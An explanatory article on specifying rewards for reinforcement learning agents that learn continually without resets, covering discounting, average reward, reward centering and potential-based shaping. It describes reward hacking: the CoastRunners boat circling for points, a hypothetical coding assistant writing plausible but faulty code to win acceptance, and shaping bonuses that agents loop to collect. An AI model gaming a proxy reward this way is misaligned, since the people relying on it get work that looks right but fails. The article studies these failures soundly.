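# Specifying rewards for reinforcement learning agents that learn from their own ongoing experience

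## Rewards, resets and agents that never stop learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the reward function is the rule that determines this number. Someone has to supply that rule, and the agent will pursue whatever the rule rewards, whether or not its designer intended it. Reward specification is the attempt to write or learn a rule that rewards the right thing. Researchers developed most of the methods on games and simulators that they could restart at will. Some of them now want agents that train without end on a single stream of experience, an unbroken sequence of observations, actions and feedback, and it is far from clear how many of the methods will work for such agents.

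### Chess as a learning problem

Chess illustrates the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. In McGill University's course slides *Lecture 5* (2026), the state is the position on the board, an action is any legal move, and the reward comes only when the game ends: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. The agent observes the position, moves, and then observes the position after its opponent's reply. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose a move from what it has observed. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, call the full record of states, actions and rewards so far the history. The agent learns by using the history to change its policy.

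The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the total reward still to come. For a game that ends at step $T$, the return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T.$$

Chess is an episodic task: it ends, and the next game starts from a fresh position. A continuing task, such as heating a building or routing traffic, has no end and no restart, so the sum above may grow without limit and cannot rank one policy against another. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

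$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Choosing a discount factor is also a choice about the agent's goals. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a chess win on the agent's 40th move is worth about 68% of its undiscounted value at the start of the game, and a win on the 80th about 45%, so the agent has a reason to win quickly even though the reward function contains no bonus for speed. Gazi and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues for one more step, which gives an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. If an agent with this discount factor acts once a second, a reward ten minutes away is discounted to about 0.25% of its original value.

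The other remedy is to maximise the average reward per step. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write it, for an agent with history $h_t$, as

$$\liminf_{k \to \infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_t + \dots + R_{t+k} \mid H_t = h_t\right],$$

where the lower limit gives a value even if the running average never settles. Any finite stretch drops out of this quantity. An agent that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 per step ever after scores the same as an agent that earned 1 from the beginning. That suits a system with an unlimited future, and it is also a little alarming, because a disaster costs nothing on this measure provided the agent eventually recovers. In practice the two criteria can come close together. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) scores agents by average reward but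 trains them with familiar discounted algorithms, and cites a result of Grand-Clément and Petrik: once the discount factor is close enough to one, any policy that is optimal for the discounted return is optimal for the average as well.

### What a game supplies for free

In a game such as chess, the rules define winning and so supply the reward. The players don't change the rules partway through, and losing uses up only computing time. The same is mostly true of good simulators. Gazi and colleagues describe the agent that beat champion human drivers at the racing simulator Gran Turismo. Its makers trained it entirely in simulation, where it could crash any number of times, and then raced it as a fixed policy that no longer learned. They could do so partly because the definition of the reward and the physics of the cars stay much the same from race to race. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026),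 who argue in *Position* that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, call this pattern "train-then-fix". They also find it in TD-Gammon at backgammon, AlphaGo at Go and OpenAI Five at Dota 2, all of which their makers trained at length and then froze.

Resets have benefits besides saving time. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list four: a reset can replenish resources that the agent has used up, undo its changes to the environment, rescue it from a bad state, and let it sample the same opening situation repeatedly. Without resets, experience arrives in one long sequence in which neighbouring moments resemble each other, and the agent cannot generally return to earlier situations at will. On their account, an episode boundary matters only if the learning system depends on its signal or if the accompanying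 reset restores something. Removing resets can severely harm the performance of even well-tried algorithms. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) investigates why soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots, performs poorly once the simulator stops resetting the robot's body on a timer.

Designers also rely on restarts, and losing them may matter more for specifying rewards than anything the agent loses. A designer who finds that a reward function encourages the wrong behaviour can correct the function, discard the agent and train a new one from scratch. Meinert and colleagues object to the related practice of tuning an algorithm's settings over several complete lifetimes, because an agent with only one lifetime could never have had the information this provides. The same objection applies to trying ten reward functions in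 ten lifetimes and keeping the best.

### When the best agents never stop learning

A task can go on forever and still have a fixed solution. If the building, the weather and the occupants' wishes followed an unchanging pattern, a heating controller could learn the best policy, then stop learning and keep running. By contrast, Abel and colleagues informally define continual reinforcement learning as a problem in which "the best agents never stop learning", and much of their paper is about defining "stop" precisely.

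They treat every agent as if it were searching through a set of simpler policies, which they call a basis. For a neural network of a given size, the basis is all the possible settings of its weights, and gradient descent is the learning rule that moves the agent from one setting to the next. An agent has a stopping point if there is some possible history after which it behaves like one member of the basis for good. Now take all the agents $\Lambda$ that a designer could build, an environment $e$ and a performance measure $v$, and collect the best ones:

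$$\Lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} v(\lambda, e).$$

Abel and colleagues define a problem as continual reinforcement learning if no agent in $\Lambda^*$, the set of best agents, ever stops learning. They say Go doesn't qualify, because an agent that has mastered the game can stop. Their example of a problem that does is a small grid world with ten versions, each with its own walls and rewarding squares. The version has a one in a thousand chance of changing at every step, and nothing in the agent's observations identifies the current one. They tested two forms of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps estimates of how much each action is worth. One form kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, and the other gradually reduced the rate to zero. Over 250 runs, the form that kept adjusting earned more reward, which they call unsurprising.

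The definition depends on the basis, which is awkward because the same environment can stop being a continual learning problem when the basis changes. Abel and colleagues reply that designers do not choose the basis freely, since memory and computing power limit what they can build. That seems right as a matter of engineering, though it means that whether a problem is continual depends on the agent as well as its environment. More importantly for reward specification, Abel and colleagues assume that a reward function captures every relevant goal of the agent and that someone has already chosen this function as part of the environment, so their theory does not address how to choose it.

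### The big world and the unrepeatable past

In the grid world, the experimenter causes the change, but the big world hypothesis gives a more general reason for agents to keep learning. Khurram Javed presented the hypothesis at the University of Alberta in March 2023 and published it with Richard Sutton in 2024. According to Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), it holds that in many problems the agent is several orders of magnitude smaller than its world, so it cannot represent the optimal policy or the optimal value function (the function that gives the expected return from each situation). In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with both men, Sutton adds that the world must be bigger than any one agent because it contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to approximate, and the most useful approximation is tuned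 to the part of the world it is in, so the agent has to learn again when it moves to another part.

The interviewers raised self-driving cars, which several companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered by asking how many engineers it took to build that simulator and to repair it each time the real road proved different. His objection is about engineering effort and leaves open whether a good enough simulator is possible. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives Javed and Sutton's reply to a further objection, that growing computing power might seem to shrink the world relative to the agent. They argue that more computing power also lets us sense the world in finer detail, so there is more to model. The same work contrasts their view with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that large models converge on a shared representation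 of reality. If so, an agent trained across rich enough simulations should transfer to the real world without further learning. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, by Lewandowski and colleagues (2025), supports Javed and Sutton's view by describing a setting in which an agent faces limits whatever its capacity, because it is part of the environment. The dispute is unresolved, but whichever side is right about modelling the world, people would still change their minds about what they want from an agent.

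The mathematics of reinforcement learning mostly assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. States can recur there, and an agent can find out what different actions lead to from the same place. Behdin and colleagues argue that deployed agents need a different formalism, the history process, in which an environment is a function

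$$e : \mathcal{H} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O}), \qquad \mathcal{H} = \bigcup_{n=0}^{\infty} (\mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{O})^n.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, $\mathcal{O}$ the set of observations, $\mathcal{H}$ the set of all finite histories and $\Delta(\mathcal{O})$ the set of probability distributions over observations. The agent's next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far. The history grows with every step, so the agent can never be in exactly the same situation twice. One can restore the Markov property by treating the whole history as the state, as Gazi and colleagues note, but such a state may be too large to use and never recurs. A designer in this setting cannot return the agent to an earlier situation to see what it would have done under a better reward.

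### Four ways a deployed agent's world changes

Behdin and colleagues sort the changes that an agent meets after deployment into four kinds. The agent's own actions cause some of these changes. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one sort of content changes what its users like, and so changes the environment for its next suggestion. When the matching algorithm at the ride-hailing company Lyft sends a driver to a passenger, the driver ends up somewhere else, so the supply of cars across the city is different for the next request.

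Other changes, such as seasons, shifting markets, new regulations or wear in a machine, happen regardless of what the agent does. Behdin and colleagues demonstrate the effect of such a change with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A policy trained beforehand and frozen fails as the friction increases, while an agent that keeps learning maintains its performance.

Goals can also change while the environment stays the same. A system's owners may revise their priorities, or a regulator may add a safety constraint, so that behaviour that deserved a high reward last year no longer does. Behdin and colleagues note that people usually impose such changes from outside, and that when a system has several objectives, both the list of objectives and their weights may change.

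Their fourth kind is novelty, meaning sequences of actions and observations that never occurred in training. Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day and constantly encounters unfamiliar patterns of code. The dangerous cases are rare events with very large negative rewards, which an agent may treat as impossible because it has never encountered one.

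Only a change of goals alters what the right reward is. The other three leave the goal the same but put the agent in situations where nobody has checked the reward function, which can do just as much damage. The recommendation system is the worst example, because the agent changes the people whose satisfaction the reward should measure.

Behdin and colleagues cite the same two companies as evidence that learning after deployment improves results. Cursor collects new user responses and updates its model every hour and a half to two hours; the updated model showed 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Lyft began updating its matching policy from live results in 2021 and credits the change with over $30 million in extra revenue a year. These are real deployments at scale, but both have an unusually convenient reward. Cursor's algorithm optimises a reward for each single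 suggestion, with no long-run return, and people accept or ignore the suggestion at once. Behdin and colleagues accordingly limit their thesis to cases where a reward signal remains available and "can be trusted". Their examples of reliable feedback include click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions. Including click-through rates is odd, given their own account of recommendation systems that reshape their users' tastes.

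### Who is building such agents

Two companies founded around this idea attracted attention in 2026. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and AlphaStar at Google DeepMind, left to start Ineffable Intelligence in London, which aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, the largest seed round ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion, and that by September it had added six people with the title of cofounder, four of them former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's. Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July, after leaving John Carmack's company Keen Technologies. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they aim to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20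 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Silver and Sutton have also proposed that such agents take their rewards from measured consequences in the world.

The research is at an early stage. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties they want in a continually learning agent, including bounded memory, credit for actions taken long ago and learning without resets. In October 2026 they knew of no published evaluation that showed all ten in one agent, though separate agents have shown some of them. PT-DQN learned in one uninterrupted run in a simulated world while the experimenters changed which objects gave a reward, without signalling the change. LiSP controlled simulated walking and hopping robots without resets, but its designers assumed that the reward function was known. Both agents had a correct reward at every moment, even when that reward was changing.

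### Proxy rewards, drift and guarantees

Outside games, it is hard to specify a reward that captures the designer's goal. The true reward is the one that would express that goal, and the proxy reward is the one the agent trains on, whether someone wrote it by hand or a network learned it. In chess the two coincide for most purposes. For a coding assistant, the proxy might be whether the programmer accepts a suggestion, and the true reward might be closer to whether the finished program works. If the assistant learns to write code that looks plausible at a glance but has hidden faults, programmers accept more suggestions and fewer programs work. This is reward hacking, behaviour that raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

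Reward drift is slower and needs no exploit. Many systems get their proxy from a reward model, a network trained on human or machine judgements to predict reward. Drift is growing disagreement between this model and the true reward. It can happen because the agent's behaviour moves away from the examples people judged, because the goal changes, or because further training alters the reward model. In a game, the designer can notice the gap, retrain the model and start over. But when an agent learns continually in a world that can't be reset, the effects of its actions under the faulty reward remain.

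Theorists have proved guarantees for some of the methods that address these problems. A guarantee consists of a conclusion, the conditions under which it holds, and the quantity it bounds. For example, a guarantee might be that, with 95% probability, the learned policy's return falls short of the best policy's by at most some small amount, provided that the environment stays fixed and the agent can restart as often as it needs. Regret is the shortfall in true return against a stated reference, and it is harder to bound when the agent cannot restart. A bound on the proxy return guarantees nothing about the true return unless some further condition relates the two.

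The conditions often fail in ways that are easy to overlook. Standard convergence results depend on the Markov property, as Behdin and colleagues stress, so they do not apply to a history process. Even average reward is a sensible measure only if the long-run average does not depend on where the agent started. Roughly, this requires that the agent can always get back to the states that matter in the long run. A production system that can fail irreversibly or lose a user for good does not meet that condition.

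## Writing a reward by hand and adding intermediate rewards

### What one number per step can express

A designer who writes a reward function has to turn a goal into one number per step. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, this is always possible, because everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as a ranking of possible histories or, when chance is involved, of probability distributions over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point onwards, it always produces the higher-ranked distribution.

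Four of their five conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

- Completeness: for any two options, the ranking puts one above the other or counts them as equal.
- Transitivity: the ranking contains no cycles.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same flip between a banana and chocolate.
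- Continuity: for any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

A ranking that meets all four has a utility function $u$, and the reward for each step can then be the change in utility. The trouble is that this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action, needs a fifth condition that Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, it means that putting the same experience $t$ in front of two histories $A$ and $B$ scales the difference between them:

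$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

A shared first step can shrink or erase the difference, but cannot reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal has a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, if and only if it meets all five conditions. Their proof lets the environment depend on the whole history, so situations need not recur, but it does require a single fixed ranking. An owner who changes priorities has no such ranking over the agent's observations alone, but may have one over a longer record that includes the owner's instructions. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the reward depend on what the designer observes.

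Some simple tasks fail the fifth condition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, a step north from a given square earns the same reward whether the agent has been walking north all along or has just turned north. A smaller example in the paper has two states and two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then either action is optimal in either state, so choosing the same action in both states is optimal too, and no Markov reward can rule it out. Adding the agent's last direction to the state fixes the grid task, because a reward for repeating that direction is then easy to write.

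Such failures are common in small problems. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no Markov reward. They also give an algorithm that uses linear programming to find a suitable reward or report that none exists. The algorithm needs an exact description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and a designer who had that list would already know how the agent should behave. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining goals as behaviour leaves the agent little to work out. Abel and colleagues also show that a task may have a Markov reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which is more worrying for an agent whose world changes.

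Limits on resources cause a different problem. Suppose a taxi company wants as many trips as possible while keeping expected energy use within 100 units a day. Plan A gives 20 trips for 100 units and plan B gives 30 trips for 120, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the company flips a coin to choose between A and plan C, which gives 10 trips for 60 units, or between B and C. The A–C gamble averages 15 trips for 80 units and the B–C gamble averages 20 trips for 90. Both are within the limit, so the B–C gamble is better. This reverses the preference between A and B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained problems can also violate continuity.

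A risk-averse agent can also need memory. In one example, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a further 0 or 1. If the objective penalises variance heavily enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. It can do this only if its state records the first result.

Critics of the hypothesis also question completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must give up goals whose values are incomparable or have no common scale. A vector of several rewards is more expressive than a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some such vector can characterise it. Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra expressiveness requires giving up at least one of their conditions. In practice, a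 taxi still has to choose between arriving on time and saving energy, so somebody has to decide how to balance the two, either in the reward or in the rule that combines several rewards.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Even when a suitable reward exists, small changes to it can have large effects. Suppose an agent in a grid world receives a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches a goal square, so the best policy is the shortest route. Adding 1 to every reward gives all policies a return of zero. Adding 2 instead gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step it stays away from the goal, so the best policy is never to reach it. In an episode of $T$ steps, adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $cT$ to the undiscounted return, so a positive constant favors longer episodes.

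Adding a constant $c$ to every reward in a continuing task adds $c$ to each policy's average reward, or $c/(1-\gamma)$ to its discounted return, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds only if the task never ends, whatever the policy. If the machine can break or its owner can switch it off, and the reward is zero from then on, a positive constant gives the agent a reason to keep going and a negative one gives it a reason to stop.

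A constant that leaves the best policy alone can still make it much harder to learn. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, explain why with a decomposition that goes back to Blackwell's work of 1962. For a policy $\pi$ with average reward $r(\pi)$, the discounted value of a state is

$$V_\pi(s) = \frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + D_\pi(s) + \varepsilon_{\pi,\gamma}(s).$$

The first term is the same in every state. The second measures how much better or worse than average it is to start from $s$, and the third vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches one. Only the differences between states help the agent choose, but it also has to learn the common term. In the paper's three-state example, the agent cycles through A, B and C and earns 3 each time it leaves A. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the values of A, B and C are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At $\gamma = 0.99$, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, and a 2%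 error in one estimate can hide the difference between the best state and the worst.

Reward centering removes the common term. The agent keeps a running estimate $\bar R$ of its average reward and learns from $R_{t+1} - \bar R_t$ in place of $R_{t+1}$. The simplest version updates the estimate by

$$\bar R_{t+1} = \bar R_t + \beta_t (R_{t+1} - \bar R_t).$$

This works when the agent learns about the policy it is following. If it learns about one policy while following another, it would estimate the wrong average, so in that case Naik and colleagues update $\bar R$ using the error in the agent's value predictions.

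They tested centering with Q-learning on a queue in which the agent accepts or rejects jobs of different priority for a limited number of servers. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the learned values had a typical size of 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. When they shifted all the rewards by constants from −8 to 8, ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently from one shift to the next, while the centered version hardly changed. They saw similar results in three other tasks without resets, two of which they also ran with neural networks. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* applies three versions of centering to the deep learning algorithms it tests.

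In a continuing task, therefore, the zero point of the reward scale need not matter much, even if it changes. Centering can be harmful in an episodic task such as the grid world above, where it would turn the reward of −1 per step into 0 and remove the agent's reason to reach the goal.

### The boat that did not need to finish

Rewarding the wrong events is a more serious problem than constants. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

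The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally. This is reward hacking as defined earlier, since the score was the proxy reward and finishing the race was close to the true one.

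Clark and Amodei suggest that the agent might learn from human demonstrations, from human judgements of its behaviour, or from many similar games in which racing has the same purpose. They add that these methods could also fail. An agent trained on games where leaving the road is only lightly penalised might learn to treat it as unimportant elsewhere.

DeepMind (2020) presents the same case as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide the agent towards a goal. In this account, the targets were meant to help the boat along the course but changed the best policy. That fairly describes the targets' role in the game, but OpenAI's agent had no separate reward for finishing that the targets could have supplemented.

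### How experts tune rewards

Designers add intermediate rewards because a reward for the final result alone can be very hard to learn from. According to *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024), when OpenAI trained a Dota 2 agent only on winning and losing, it learned about ten times more slowly than with the usual reward and stalled for a time midway. The usual reward was a weighted sum of many signals from the game. People who knew the game well chose the weights at the start, and the team adjusted them only a handful of times afterwards.

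In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. To study the effects of this practice, Booth and colleagues used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

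Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true measure. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. One function gave a reward of 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained with it spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 training steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99. Rankings also changed with the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted when its success depends on one algorithm or setting in this way. An agent that adjusts its own learning settings over a long life could therefore move away from the settings for which its designer tuned the reward.

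Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning an hour each to train the best agent they could. Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry would have worked, but 97% of participants added intermediate rewards. Of the reward functions they submitted, 83% led to the right policy when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when food and water were in opposite corners. In 15 of the 22 cases where the researchers could check for overfitting, the participant had earlier tried a function that did much better than the final choice with at least one standard algorithm.

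Participants' remarks during the session suggest why so many functions were wrong. Most (83%) scored each situation by how good it seemed on its own, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. Each number looks sensible on its own, but getting 0.3 per step for standing at the water adds up to more than the reward from the risky trip to the food, so the best policy is to drink forever. Another participant told the experimenter that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", yet submitted a function that gave 0.5 for it.

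Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers one toy problem with a known measure of success, so the percentages may not carry over to robots or software. The mistake itself is probably general, since Knox and Stone had earlier found that non-experts who give agents feedback also tend to ignore how rewards accumulate. A continuing task has no final step to limit the total, so a small positive reward for the wrong situation is worth more the longer the agent's horizon.

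A team can often correct such errors by watching the agent. Sony AI's racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, earned reward for fast progress around the track and lost some for leaving the course, hitting a wall or losing grip. According to the team, whom Mathewson quotes, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent and collect large rewards for progress without risking a collision. The designers added a reward for passing, and the agent learned to overtake. In simulation, they could make such changes as often as they liked.

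The passing reward also shows how easily a correction can create a new loophole. If overtaking earned a bonus and being overtaken carried no penalty, two cars could both accumulate reward by repeatedly passing each other. Making the penalty for losing a place equal to the bonus for gaining one would remove this incentive.

### Bonuses that the agent has to pay back

That rule has a general form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a designer can add certain intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which typically estimates how close the state is to the goal. On each move from $s$ to $s'$ the agent receives, on top of the original reward,

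$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a trajectory of $T$ steps the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes: each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts the same amount. Everything cancels except the two ends. If the last term vanishes, the bonuses total $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent did in between, so the value of every policy $\pi$ changes by the same amount:

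$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s).$$

Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, derives the result for optimal policies another way. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best return available after action $a$ in state $s$. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation that defines $Q^*$ gives the corresponding equation for the new reward, so the new action values are $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The same amount is subtracted from the value of every action in a state, so the best action doesn't change. Nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

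In an episodic task, the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, can depend on how and when the episode ends. Giving the final state a potential of zero removes it. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward on every step is equivalent to shaping with a uniform potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$, so it is harmless in a continuing task. In an episodic task, the potential would have to return to zero at the end. A plain constant leaves out the bonus for that change, so it can change which policy is optimal.

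In Klassen's example of a cyclist, the agent can collect a bonus for progress repeatedly because moving back doesn't cancel it. Four positions lie in a row before a goal. Each move between them gives a reward of -1, and the last move into the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. Moving forward one position now gives 2 and moving back still gives -1, so each round trip gives a total of 1. Without discounting, the cyclist gets more reward by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. The designer can prevent this by instead giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adding the change in potential to the reward for each move. A forward move still gets the extra 3, but a backward move loses 3, so the round trip gives a total of -2, as it did with the original rewards.

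Whether the naive bonus does any harm depends on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the cyclist should still ride to the goal, because a reward of 100 soon is worth more than a long series of small gains. Above about 0.995, the small gains are worth more. A designer who raises the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 to give a continually running agent more foresight might therefore make the bonus harmful.

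Something very similar happened in a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. The boat in CoastRunners earned its points in the same way, since it kept the points for hitting a target after the target reappeared. If it had lost those points each time the target reappeared, it would have gained nothing by circling in the lagoon.

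Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any change to the reward without the potential form, other than multiplying all rewards by a positive number, will alter the best policy in some environment, unless the designer can assume more about the environment. The potential form is therefore the natural choice when the designer does not know in advance what environment the agent will face. But it preserves the best policy under the original reward, so it does not correct a flawed reward. If OpenAI had added a potential to the CoastRunners score, staying in the lagoon would still have been the best policy.

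### Potentials on an unbroken stream

Most results in reinforcement learning are weaker without resets, but this one mostly still holds. The telescoping sum is algebra on a single trajectory, so it does not need states to recur, and it works even if the potential depends on the whole history. If $|\Phi|$ never exceeds some bound $M$, the term left over after $T$ steps is at most $\gamma^T M$ in size, which goes to zero as $T$ grows. The bonuses then change the discounted return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is fixed before the agent acts.

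Without a bound on the potential, this can fail. Suppose the potential starts at 1 and the agent can make it grow by a factor of $1/\gamma$ on every step. Each bonus is zero while the growth continues. If the growth stops, the later bonuses are negative and their discounted total, measured from the start, is −1. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the potential growing forever. Slower growth, such as a fixed increase per step, is safe with discounting because the factor $\gamma^T$ shrinks faster than the potential grows.

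When the agent maximizes average reward, an unbounded potential can change the goal. The natural bonus in this setting has no discount, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, and its average over $T$ steps is $(\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0))/T$, which goes to zero if the potential is bounded. But if $\Phi$ is the total distance a car has driven, the average goes to the car's average speed, and the bonus becomes part of the goal. That may be acceptable in racing, but not for a delivery van, which could increase its reward by taking detours. Measuring the car's position within the current lap would keep the potential bounded, but the car would then receive a negative bonus at the finish line that cancels the bonuses from the rest of the lap.

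Mixing the two conventions causes a subtler error. Suppose a designer uses the discounted bonus $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ but the agent maximises average reward. In the long run, the states the agent enters and the states it leaves have the same distribution, so the average bonus is $(\gamma - 1)$ times the mean potential $\bar\Phi_\pi$ under the policy:

$$r'(\pi) = r(\pi) - (1-\gamma)\,\bar\Phi_\pi.$$

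With $\gamma = 0.99$, shaping can reverse the order of two heating policies. Suppose the better one earns an average of 1.00 per step in states with a mean potential of 50, and the worse one earns 0.90 in states with a mean potential of 10. After shaping, they earn 0.50 and 0.80. Designers give high potentials to desirable states, so the error penalises policies that stay in them. It can reorder two policies only if their average rewards differ by less than $(1-\gamma)$ times the range of $\Phi$.

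The simplest way to avoid this is to use $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ whenever the objective is average reward. An agent that trains on discounted return may keep the discounted bonus if the experimenter leaves the bonus out when measuring the agent's average reward. The bonus must also use the same discount factor as the agent. Naik and colleagues suggest that centering could let an agent change its discount factor during its life, lowering it when the world becomes unpredictable. A bonus that still used the old factor would then no longer cancel.

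Designers may also want to revise a potential as they learn more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that they can, if the bonus uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t).$$

The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* give the same form for problems with a finite horizon. The sum again telescopes to $\gamma^T\Phi_T(s_T) - \Phi_0(s_0)$, so on an endless stream the potentials only need to share a common bound.

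On each step, the program has to subtract the potential it used on the previous step, even if the designer has since revised it. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the agent received 5 on entering a state and the designer raises that state's potential to 8 while the agent is there. Under the correct formula, the agent receives the missing 3 on its next step if it stays, and loses 8 when it leaves for a state of potential zero. A program that used the latest potential for both states would subtract 8 on departure without ever having given the agent the 3. Each revision would then add a small reward or penalty unrelated to the goal. Revising the potential cannot change what the agent is working towards, so if the owner's priorities change, the designer has to change the original reward.

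### What the learner does on the way

The theorem concerns the ranking of policies, but designers add intermediate rewards to influence how the agent behaves before it has found a good policy. Ng, Harada and Russell reported that potentials based on distance or on subgoals can greatly reduce learning time. In one of their grid worlds, a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction, so they estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. They tried both this estimate and half of it as potentials. The ideal potential would be the optimal value function, since the new optimal values would then be zero everywhere and the agent would have very little left to learn, but a designer who already had that function would have little need to train the agent.

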